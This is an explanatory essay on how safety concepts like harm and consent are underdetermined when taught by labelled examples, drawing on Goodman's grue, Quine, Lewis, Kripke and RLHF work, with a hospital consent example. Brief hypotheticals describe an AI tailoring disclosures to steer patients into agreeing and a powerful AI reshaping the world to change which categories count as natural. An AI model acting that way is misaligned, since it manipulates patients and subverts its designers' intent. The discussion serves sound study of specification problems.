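# Underdetermination of Safety Concepts Specified by Examples

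## What does it mean to specify harm or consent by examples?

Specifying a concept by examples means teaching it to an artificial intelligence (AI) system through labelled cases instead of a definition. Each label is a verdict on the case, such as "harmful", "not harmful", "consent" or "no consent". The designer supplies the labelled cases, and a learning procedure produces a rule that reproduces the verdicts and extends them to new cases. The way the system treats new cases is called its generalisation. The method matters for AI safety because developers want systems that avoid harming people and respect their consent, but neither harm nor consent has a generally accepted definition.

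The people who choose and label the examples want the system to learn a particular concept, the intended concept, but the system receives only the examples. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules can classify other cases differently. This is called underdetermination, and philosophers discussed it well before machine learning existed. The standard illustration is Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", the subject of the next section. The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which the designer drew the examples. Underdetermination matters most for cases unlike those, which researchers call out of distribution.

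### Conveying a concept by definition

The obvious alternative to examples is to state the conditions under which the word applies. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that autonomous systems need a formal definition of harm because they lack the informal understanding that people act on.

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone exactly when that person would have been better off, all things considered, without it. The paper gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. A second drug cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. The definition explains why doctors prefer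 the first drug even though survival is the same. The first drug leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would have, while the second harms one patient in ten, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) builds on this definition to measure how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to cause.

The definition goes wrong when a second cause would have done the same damage. Beckers and colleagues take their main illustration from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him strikes his body. Without the heart attack, he would have died at practically the same moment. The heart attack therefore left him no worse off, so by the definition it did not harm him. This is hard to believe, because the heart attack killed him.

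Philosophers call this pattern preemption, and it can arise in decisions that a machine might make. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that it has not clearly identified. One of two neighboring camps holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. Since the rebels would have killed the same people, the definition implies that the drone harmed none of them. A rule against causing harm, defined this way, would not have forbidden the bombing.

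Beckers and colleagues offer a repair in two parts. Their causal test holds fixed some of what actually happened and then removes the suspected cause. In Batman's case, it holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack. He then lives, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death. They also add a default level of well-being, and count an outcome as harm only if it falls below that default. The default distinguishes harm from a mere failure to benefit, but somebody has to choose it. They suggest that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects tips. The causal structure is the same in both restaurants, and the payoffs can be too. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows where people who disagree about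 harm differ. But a designer who hoped to hand over a finished definition would still need someone who already understands harm to choose the default.

Hanna (2016), in *Harm*, defends the original definition against two common objections. Daniel Immerman instead proposed comparing the victim's situation with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that his proposal faces fatal problems when an agent performs several actions at once.

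Bioethics has a standard formula for consent, which makes it look more tractable, but each term in the formula needs a further account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains its title as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Courts and ethicists have used three standards for what a patient must learn: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this patient would find pertinent given her own values. Another reference article, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists five elements and then gives a better list of seven, but concedes that neither adequately expresses what informed consent means.

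### Conveying a concept by cases

Designers turned to examples because people can often recognise what they cannot define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observe that many tasks have goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify", such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a simple scoring formula for either task, but a system that maximises the score will often fail to do what the programmer wanted.

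Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network then learned to estimate a reward for each moment of behaviour. If R₁ and R₂ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

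Training adjusts the reward estimates until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and a second learning process trains the robot to earn a high estimated reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a scoring formula for this behaviour by hand.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the same approach to harm in conversation. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, deliberately left "harmless" undefined and for the most part let paid crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". The workers tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies and, at each turn, picked the more harmful of two responses. The first round produced 42,000 such comparisons, alongside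 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people's intuitions are complex, easy to elicit and difficult to formalise. (Labellers also disagree with one another, which raises the separate question of whose concept the labels express.)

Systems can receive examples as demonstrations as well as preference labels of this kind. A person performs the task, and the system either imitates the performance or infers a goal from it. Christiano and colleagues point out that this does not directly help with behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human one.

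Many developers also train a safety classifier, a model that sorts requests or replies into harmful and harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one trained on three groups of prompts. Some ask for unsafe help. Others are harmless but resemble a particular kind of harmful request in topic and vocabulary, differing only in intent. The rest are everyday requests about topics such as schoolwork, health or the news. The near misses provide much of the information about where the boundary lies, because a classifier trained only on extreme cases could place it almost anywhere between them.

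A developer can also skip training and put sample cases in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers. The first model that Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers performed much like a plain language model whose prompt contained sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Some of this work still uses written definitions. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) takes its seven harm categories from a public standard so that its verdicts can be compared with those of other systems. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) gives its classifier a definition of a few lines, which counts a prompt as harmful if, for instance, it attempts to extract sensitive information or generate misleading content. Such wording names the area of concern but leaves open which information is sensitive and which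 content is misleading, so much still depends on the labelled cases. Some developers now rely more on written rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly.

### The hope that cases need no shared concepts

A definition in words works only for a reader who already understands the words. If a designer tells a system that consent must be "free of pressure", the instruction is useful only as far as the system's notion of pressure matches the designer's. Labelled cases appear to avoid the need to assume that the system has human concepts. The designer supplies descriptions of cases with a verdict on each, and the system looks for whatever separates the positive cases from the negative ones.

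An early exchange about AI safety shows why the hope is doubtful. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then basing a more intelligent machine's values on what they learned. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) answered with an imaginary training set in which three smiles are labelled positive and eight other items (frowns, cats, a boat and a car) are labelled negative. Two rules can both reproduce all eleven labels yet disagree about whether a molecule-sized smiley face, which the machine encounters later, is a smile. Yudkowsky argued that which rule the machine adopts depends on how it performs induction. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well is usually called its inductive bias.

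Hibbard objected that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by a molecular picture. This is a fair complaint against anyone who assumes a crude classifier. But a machine is "fooled" only relative to the human rule, and the eleven labels fit other rules too. Hibbard must therefore also assume that a capable machine will tend to generalise as people do. That may be true of some machines, but a method that depends on it still relies on shared concepts, through the system's inductive bias rather than the designer's words.

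### Twelve cases of consent

Suppose a hospital wants a system to recognise when a patient has consented to a procedure. The designer describes each case by six yes/no features: whether the person said yes, knew the material facts, was free of pressure, was competent to decide, and could withdraw, and whether the agreement was recorded. These features follow the medical literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses information, voluntariness and capacity as requirements of valid consent and mentions a specific right to withdraw from research. It also notes that people express consent in ways that range from a signature to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe.

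The staff of this hospital are conscientious and record an agreement exactly when the first four features all hold. The designer takes twelve distinct cases from the hospital and labels them.

| Case | Said yes | Knew the facts | Free of pressure | Competent | Could withdraw | Recorded | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | consent |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | consent |
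| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no consent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no consent |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no consent |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no consent |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no consent |
| 8 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no consent |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no consent |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no consent |
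| 11 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no consent |
| 12 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no consent |

The designer chose the cases with some care. Cases 3 to 6 each lack just one of the first four features, and case 2 differs from case 1 only in that the person could not withdraw, perhaps because the procedure was a single injection. The designer intends rule A, which counts a case as consent if and only if the person said yes, knew the material facts, was free of pressure and was competent. Rule B, which is much shorter, counts a case as consent if and only if a record of the agreement exists. Both rules give the correct label in all twelve rows.

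More examples from the same hospital would not distinguish between the two rules. Six yes/no features allow 64 possible cases. In 32 of them, the record matches the first four features, as it always does at this hospital, and the two rules give the same answer. In the other 32, the record does not match those features and the rules always give different answers, but the designer has labelled none of these cases.

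Suppose the system is now used in a hospital with different practices. One patient understands the procedure, is competent and under no pressure, can withdraw at any time, and says yes aloud, but nobody writes it down. She has consented only under rule A. A second patient, also competent, unpressured and free to withdraw, says yes and signs a form too long for him to follow, without learning the material facts. He has consented only under rule B.

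## Why do the same examples support conflicting rules?

The two consent rules agree on every case that the designer labelled, so choosing between them requires a principle beyond the labels. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that the most obvious principle, that a generalisation gains support from its instances, fails. On this principle, each green emerald supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman set aside David Hume's question of whether past regularities justify any prediction, and asked why people accept some extrapolations from their evidence and dismiss others that fit it equally well. He called this the new riddle of induction, and called the predicates that support acceptable extrapolations projectible.

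### Grue and bleen

An object is "grue" if and only if it is green and someone examines it before a fixed future time t, or it is blue and nobody examines it before t. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped.

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Nothing has to change colour on this definition. A grue emerald that stays underground until after t was blue all along.

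Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, gives the example of a thousand green emeralds. Since someone has already examined them, they are all grue as well. If instances support a generalisation, these stones support "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally. But the grue generalisation implies that the emeralds still underground at t are blue. Goodman invented other such predicates, including "emerose", which applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. With the right predicate, the same thousand stones can support any prediction about the rest.

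The form of a definition cannot show which predicate is suspect. Many people first object that "grue" is a trick because its definition joins two unrelated conditions and mentions a time. Goodman replied that this depends on which predicates one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", which also joins two unrelated conditions and mentions a time.

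Rudolf Carnap and Richard Swinburne tried to restrict induction to qualitative predicates, which Swinburne defines as those a person can apply to an object without knowing how it relates to any particular time or place. Green qualifies because a person can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date. Thorn and Schurz (2024) object in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* that the restriction excludes good inferences. A random sample can show roughly what share of a group was born in France, even though "born in France" refers to a place. The restriction also allows bad predicates. A description detailed enough to fit only the objects in the sample need not mention any time or place, and joining it by "or" to an arbitrary property produces a predicate with the same effect as grue.

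### Consent and consent*

The same construction works for consent. The six yes/no features combine to give 64 kinds of case, and the designer has labelled 12 of them. "Consent*" means consent in the labelled kinds and recorded agreement in the others. "Record*" means recorded agreement in the labelled kinds and consent in the others. Ordinary consent can then be defined as consent* in the labelled kinds and record* in the others. If a learner's basic vocabulary contained the starred terms, ordinary consent would be the concept with the awkward definition.

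Consent* looks as contrived as grue. In the hospital example, however, it turns out to be a familiar rule. Consent and recorded agreement coincide in all twelve labelled kinds, so a rule that follows consent there and follows the records elsewhere simply follows the records everywhere. It gives the same verdict as rule B in all 64 kinds. (For the same reason, record* matches rule A.)

This makes the designer's problem harder than Goodman's. Most replies to Goodman depend on finding a defect in grue that green lacks. Rule B has no such defect, since it mentions neither a date nor a list of labelled cases, and a hospital clerk could apply it without finding it strange. To help the designer, an answer to the riddle would have to give a reason to prefer rule A to rule B, as well as exclude bizarre predicates.

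### Goodman's answer: entrenchment

Goodman's own solution is to favour the more entrenched predicate, the one people have more often used to generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones. Green has a long record of such use and grue has none, so people should generalise using green where the two conflict. Goodman did not think that this record reveals categories that exist in nature. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, agrees with Goodman's preference for the term "relevant" kinds, which covers kinds that are "habitual or traditional or devised for a new purpose".

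Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, doubts that anyone can measure entrenchment. It is unclear when a past hypothesis is the same as a present one, or how to weigh thousands of quick experiments at home against one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He adds that entrenchment would favour an old theory with many patches over a simple and accurate new one.

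The chemistry of xenon shows how an entrenched predicate can mislead. Chemists had long regarded the gas as inert when, on 23 March 1962, Neil Bartlett produced its first known reaction by combining it with platinum hexafluoride. Anyone who had projected the grue-like predicate "unreactive if tested before that date, reactive if tested from then on" would have made a better forecast. Goodman could accept this, since he never claimed that projectible predicates always succeed. But entrenchment depends on which predicates people have relied on, so a learner with a different past would have different entrenched predicates.

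Suppose the hospital's system had previously worked only with administrative databases, where every entry had a field for recorded agreement and almost none described pressure or understanding. Rule B would then be the entrenched rule, judged by the system's own history. The designer could tell the system to defer to past human usage instead. But the system would then need to know how people have used the word "consent", which specification by examples was supposed to make unnecessary.

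### Quine's answer: innate similarity

Willard Van Orman Quine looked for the source of projectibility in psychology. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connects Goodman's puzzle with "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". He argues, in a passage quoted in the reference article *Natural kind*, that some standard of similarity must be innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some prior spacing of qualities, every stimulus would be equally similar to every other, and no animal could form a habit. This prior spacing is an inductive bias in the sense introduced earlier.

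Quine explained the success of the human spacing by natural selection. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before they reproduced. If blue berries are nutritious and green ones are poisonous, an animal gains nothing from a colour sense that changes on an arbitrary date. In a passage reproduced in *Quine on evolving similarity*, he also describes how a person's innate standards of similarity change with maturity and eventually give way, in theoretical science, to standards that depend on scientific hypotheses.

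The explanation covers creatures with an ancestry like ours. Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent that directly sees objects as grue or bleen, and they use it to challenge a proposal by Wolfgang Freitag. Freitag holds that a projection fails when its evidence depends on a property that the observer knows belongs to all the sampled objects and nothing else. A person learns that an emerald is grue by seeing that it is green and noting that it was examined before t. Only the sampled emeralds were examined before t, so Freitag's principle blocks the projection of grue. The imagined agent sees directly that the emerald is grue and needs the date to work out that it is green, so the same principle blocks the projection of green. Quine's answer has the same weakness, because the agent's innate spacing would group grue things together.

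An AI system gets its similarity space from its design and training, and philosophers such as Cameron Buckner have asked whether image classifiers track features that people do not notice. Even a faithful copy of human perception would do little to help a system learn the concept of consent. Cases of informed, unpressured agreement may look nothing alike, while signings tend to share a form, a pen and a desk, so perceptual similarity could easily group cases by the presence of paperwork. People probably learn to recognise pressure and understanding through years of dealing with one another. This resembles the acquired standards of similarity that Quine describes more than the innate ones.

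*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a text from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, distinguishes philosophical problems that successful AI must solve from those it must evade, and puts Quine's problem among those to evade. An engineer can evade it by building in a similarity measure that seems sensible and checking the results. That works well when errors are found quickly and do little harm. But a system that followed rule B in the hospital with different practices could treat many patients without their consent before anyone noticed, especially if the auditors also relied on the records.

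### Lewis's answer: natural properties

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a standard that does not depend on any learner. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that things which share a natural property genuinely resemble each other. The most natural properties are those that fundamental physics tries to list. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from physics. Green needs a long chain, and grue needs a longer one because its definition includes everything in the definitions of green and blue plus a condition about examination. On this view, people who project grue are wrong about the world, even if they use the word fluently.

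Thorn and Schurz develop a related idea about intrinsic properties and test it by simulation. An object's intrinsic properties depend only on how it and its parts are. On their account, being green is intrinsic but being grue is not. They assume that the learner samples at random and that sampling does not change the objects' intrinsic properties. In their simulations, the learner draws 100 objects from a domain of 10,000 and assumes that a property is as common in the domain as in the sample. The average error is just under four percentage points for an ordinary property that half the domain has, and smaller for rarer or more common properties.

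They then define a version of grue that applies to green objects in the sample and non-green objects outside it. If the whole domain is green, all 100 sampled objects are grue and the other 9,900 are not. The learner predicts that everything is grue, but only 1% of objects are, an error of 99 percentage points.

The simulation alone would not persuade someone who thinks in terms of grue. Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that they could have programmed it so that membership in the grue-like set stayed fixed whichever sample the learner drew, and projecting green would then have failed. They reply that greenness is in fact the stable property of emeralds and that an agent who denies this is mistaken, a claim they rest on common sense and established science. This is a fair reply to a philosopher who accepts both, but it does not help a system that starts with twelve labelled cases and has to find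 out which properties are stable.

Their conditions also fail in the hospital example. The designer took every case from one hospital, so the sample could not include the kinds of cases on which the two rules disagree. A random sample from both hospitals would eventually have included some of them, and their labels would have ruled out rule B. Those labels would be needed to rule it out, because rule B is no less stable than rule A, since whether a record exists does not depend on which cases the designer labels.

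Lewis's ranking may even favour the wrong rule. A record is a mark on paper or an entry in a database, and its definition in terms of physics, though long, is probably shorter than that of "free of pressure" or "knew the material facts". Natural properties still have some practical value. In a further simulation, Thorn and Schurz used objects that formed clusters in a space of four measurable qualities. Predicates that matched the clusters supported more reliable predictions from small samples than predicates that did not. This would help a designer with few examples if real cases of consent form a cluster in the qualities that the system measures.

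Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, objects that Goodman's riddle needs a perfect symmetry between the two descriptions, which exists only in a contrived world with very few facts, or if someone translates the whole of science into grue-like terms. In ordinary circumstances, other facts distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction can use them. This is persuasive about emeralds, since geologists know a great deal about what gives minerals their colours. But the designer's table is close to Norton's contrived world. It describes each case by six features and a label, and leaves out everything a person would use to see why understanding matters more than paperwork, such as what happens to patients who sign forms they do not understand.

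### Simplicity, and Scorzato's proposal

The length of a statement depends on the language it is written in, which is a problem for the many scientists who would say that "All emeralds are green" wins because it is simpler. In a language that has the word "grue", "All emeralds are grue" is just as short. In Scorzato's extreme example, any theory, however complicated, can be given a single very short assumption, Ξ = 0, by defining the new symbol Ξ so that Ξ = 0 holds exactly when all the theory's original assumptions hold. Formal measures of simplicity, which a later section examines, need a fixed language for the same reason.

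Scorzato's remedy is to let measurement constrain the language. He argues that a direct measurement gives a central value surrounded by a single unbroken range of uncertainty. A thermometer reading may be 20 ± 1 °C, but never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C". In more than one dimension, the region of uncertainty must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. He adapts this requirement from Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural properties form convex regions in a space of qualities.

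Suppose that someone first examines an emerald at almost exactly t and is slightly uncertain about both its colour and the time. The possible combinations of colour and time form a single continuous range when described in terms of green and blue, but that range splits in two when described in terms of grue and bleen, because the stone is grue if it was examined just before t and bleen if it was examined just after. The split shows that the observer measured colour and time and calculated grueness from them.

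Scorzato argues that grue would not have equal standing with green even if somebody built a detector that measured grue directly. The detector could report a wide range that covers both halves of the split box, but it would then be less accurate than a colour meter and a clock. Matching their accuracy would require a new measurable quantity, which would have to be included among the theory's assumptions.

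Scorzato then counts two formulations of a theory as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and predict the same measurements with the same precision. He defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation:

C(M) = the smallest length of P(M′), over all formulations M′ equivalent to M,

where P(M′) is the set of assumptions in formulation M′. The formula Ξ = 0 is generally no longer an allowed abbreviation, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with the required precision. Between two equally accurate theories, scientists should drop the more complex one if the difference exceeds the uncertainty in estimating complexity.

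His example is a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except these supposed liars and then say that Ξ-people rarely lie, which is as short as the ordinary claim that people rarely lie. But if scientists used the new term throughout science, every survey would have to record whether each respondent said they had lived in Bielefeld. The original wording of consent* has the same drawback, because anyone who applies it must keep a list of the kinds of case already labelled.

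Scorzato acknowledges that convexity alone does not identify projectible theories. A general requirement of convexity would exclude good theories that use quantities nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark. It would still allow a crude law with a long list of exceptions, because such a law can consist entirely of convex properties. He also grants that the line between direct and derived measurement is largely conventional and that scientists can only estimate complexity. He presents the proposal as a description of how scientists choose theories and does not claim that the simpler theory is more likely to be true.

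Scorzato's measure of complexity is independent of language only once we specify what the learner can measure, so a system with different sensors could rank the same theories differently. In the hospital example, if the system measures the six features directly, his measure seems to favor rule B, because both rules fit all twelve labels but rule A lists four conditions and rule B lists one. A defender could reply that a theory of consent has to account for far more than twelve cases, and that rule B would need many exceptions to cover the rest of medicine and law. That is probably right, but the extra evidence would come from people who already distinguish consent from paperwork.

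### A world where grue is useful

All these answers treat grue as a predicate to avoid. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a planet where it would be useful. Several small, mainly green suns are always in the sky, and a large, mainly blue sun rises and sets on a regular schedule. Emeralds there always look green and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up, so the inhabitants call them grue. Armstrong's grue depends on the present time, not on when someone first examined the object. The inhabitants can apply the word without knowing the time, since they can identify a diamond by its hardness. What they call grue is roughly what people on Earth call white, and both words apply to things that reflect green and blue light. Bleen would be useless there but useful on a planet with one large green sun and many small blue ones.

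Armstrong's other example is energy, one of the most useful quantities in science. Its definition would sound contrived if a philosopher proposed it, because it adds together terms for an object's height, the square of its speed, its temperature, its composition and its mass. Armstrong concludes that categories are natural relative to the world in which someone uses them. On Earth, a person can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the time, and can learn the time from a clock without seeing the object. Because people normally get the two kinds of information separately, green is a better category here than grue.

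Armstrong warns that someone could change these facts about the world. A deranged person or a powerful AI could shut everything away in boxes, smash the clocks and install detectors that report only whether an object is currently bleen. It would then be easy to learn that an object was bleen but hard to learn that it was blue. If a designer told a system to use whichever categories are natural, the system could change what that instruction meant.

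A hospital could cause a similar change without malice. Suppose its administrators, or an AI system they put in charge of admissions, require a signed form before every procedure and keep no other record of what was said. Anyone can then check for a form in seconds, but will struggle to find out whether the patient understood or felt pressured. Recorded agreement becomes the category that best predicts everything else in the files, and the next designer who draws labelled examples from those files will have even less evidence to distinguish rule A from rule B.

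## Is there a fact about which rule the examples were meant to show?

Goodman's riddle is about which of several rules the evidence supports. It arose in the hospital example because the designer meant rule A, but the labels also fit rule B. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a different problem from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke's imaginary sceptic asks what makes it true that a person meant one rule and not another. If nothing does, the system has no correct rule to find, however good its inductive bias.

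### Plus and quus

Kripke's example is addition. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (For a real person the threshold would be higher, but everyone has done only finitely many sums, so there is always some threshold.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

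All her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus and wants to keep using the word as before, she should answer 5.

Kripke called this suggestion "absolutely wild", but he thought that if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. More evidence would therefore not help her answer the sceptic, who asks which of these facts amounts to her meaning *plus*.

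She might say that she learned a general procedure, such as counting two piles together. But she has only counted small piles, and by "count" she may have meant an operation that gives 5 whenever one of the piles has 57 or more things. A mental image or special feeling that accompanied her past sums could be reinterpreted in the same way. She might also say that plus is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what the fact is.

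A successful answer has to determine the correct result for every sum, including those nobody has considered. Philosophers call this the extensionality condition, and most accept it. Kripke added a more controversial normativity condition, which requires the answer to show why the woman should say 125, given what she meant.

The argument applies to every word, so it is not an objection to examples in particular. A designer who wrote out rule A in full would face the same question about what "free of pressure" meant.

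### A case the labelling team has never seen

Suppose five people label cases for the hospital and have agreed about thousands of them. In all these cases, the patient read a standard leaflet or talked to a doctor. The hospital then lets an AI system write the disclosures, the explanations patients receive before they decide. For one patient, the system reads her messages and medical history and presents the material facts in the order and tone most likely to make her agree. Everything it writes is true, and it leaves out nothing important. She is competent, understands what she reads, and says yes.

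Under a narrow rule, pressure consists of threats, bribes and other people's insistence, so this patient consented. Under a broad rule, pressure also includes a text tailored to win one reader's agreement, so she did not consent. The two rules produce the same result in every earlier case, just as plus and quus do for small numbers. Both are versions of rule A, so saying that the team meant rule A does not settle which one they meant. No sane person would have meant quus, but a sensible labeller could have meant either of these rules.

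### What people would have said

The most widely discussed reply to the sceptic is that meaning depends on dispositions. On this view, the woman meant plus because she would have answered 125 if someone had asked her earlier. Likewise, the labelling team meant the broad rule if they would have answered "no consent" to a tailored disclosure.

One objection is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that nobody could take them in before dying. If quus differs from plus only for those numbers, a person's dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions extend to situations that will never occur. A fragile glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same kind of object there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need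 a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not show that she now has the potential to become world champion.

The limit on how much a person can review is a minor problem for the labelling team, since the disclosure is short and somebody can ask the five labellers about it. It would matter more if the system had adapted to the patient over years of conversation that no labeller could review.

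Error is a more serious problem. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, she would mean some other function for which 28 is correct, and nobody could make a systematic mistake. Jared Warren suggests counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, meaning those in which the speaker is clear-headed and nothing is interfering with her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant a quus-like function and kept making mistakes could give the same answers in those situations as someone who meant plus. It is hard to see how to rule out this possibility without stipulating that the speaker means plus.

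Warren's suggestion has a further difficulty in the hospital case. The labellers also have to read the disclosure, and a text that persuaded the patient may persuade them too. Normal conditions for labelling would have to exclude texts that interfere with a reader's judgement, but the team is still trying to decide whether a tailored text does this.

Kripke also objected that a disposition describes what a person will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. A labeller who is unsure how to classify the disclosure wants a reason for one verdict, and predicting her own answer does not give her one. A system trained to predict the labels learns what the team will say, so it can learn their systematic mistakes along with their good judgements.

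Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, consider the same reply on behalf of language models. Training gives a model something like a disposition, a probability for each possible next word in each type of context. They answer that the sceptic can ask whether this is a plus disposition or a quus disposition. Probabilities learned from one range of cases do not guarantee the right answers outside it. They also study this problem in experiments on addition, which a later section describes.

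### Eligible meanings

David Lewis also used natural properties, discussed earlier as an answer to grue, against Kripke's sceptic. He argued that someone who adds large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while someone who "quadds" them is doing something different. Nothing in the woman's mind amounts to an intention to treat large numbers differently, so plus is the more "eligible" meaning. On this view, a speaker's use of a word fits several meanings, and she means the most natural one. The naturalness of plus helps make it true that the woman meant plus, as well as giving other people a reason to think so.

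Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that if the structure of the world determines what people mean by "plus", it is hard to explain why they have authority about what they mean. They usually know this without comparing how natural the candidate meanings are, and others normally defer to them about it.

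Lewis's idea would exclude a rule that counts tailored disclosures as pressure only on Tuesdays. It helps less in choosing between the narrow and broad rules. Defenders of the broad rule can state it without the list whose extra item, "or a tailored text", may make it look worse. They can say that pressure is any influence aimed at getting agreement regardless of the patient's own reasons. Even if the narrow rule had the shorter definition in terms of physics, few labellers would see that as a reason to approve the disclosure.

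### Agreement with a community

Kripke did not think that any fact about the woman could answer the sceptic. He offered a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf, in which he gave up looking for such a fact and described when people are entitled to talk about meaning. They may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre, as answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be. Talking this way is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who will go on counting as she does.

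Critics reply that the solution relies on what it gives up, because its statement of when people may say that Jones means addition is itself a rule. The sceptic can ask what makes it this rule and not a quus-like one. Some philosophers respond that talk of meaning has a purpose other than stating facts, but sentences with other purposes also have correct and incorrect uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" The condition for using this sentence correctly might be that he plans to write a fugue, or it might be that he plans to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel after it. Something still has to rule out the second condition.

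George Wilson reads Kripke more mildly. On his reading, the argument defeats only the idea that a word's meaning comes from a standard singled out in advance, and people settle what they mean by a word over time. His reading has critics too, but it fits the labelling team well. The team had no agreement about tailored disclosures before anyone had seen one. If they now vote three to two for "no consent", the verdict may be sensible, but the two who lost did not make a mistake like forgetting to carry when adding. The vote can establish a rule for the next tailored disclosure without showing that the earlier labels already contained that rule.

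It is also unclear whose agreement should count, since the hospital's patients might vote differently from its labellers. (A later section examines how far labellers agree with one another.)

Barman and colleagues point out that communal agreement does less for a model than for a person. Other speakers correct a person throughout her life, but a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. Similarly, a system that trains once on the hospital's labels has the results of the team's past discussions but takes no part in later ones.

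### The regress of interpretations

Many readers think Wittgenstein himself rejected the assumption behind Kripke's problem. *Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein 1953) describes a pupil who has learned to write down number series and has passed tests up to 1000. When his teacher tells him to continue the series "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He naturally understands the order as other people would understand an instruction to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and a larger number after each further thousand. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he thinks he is following them.

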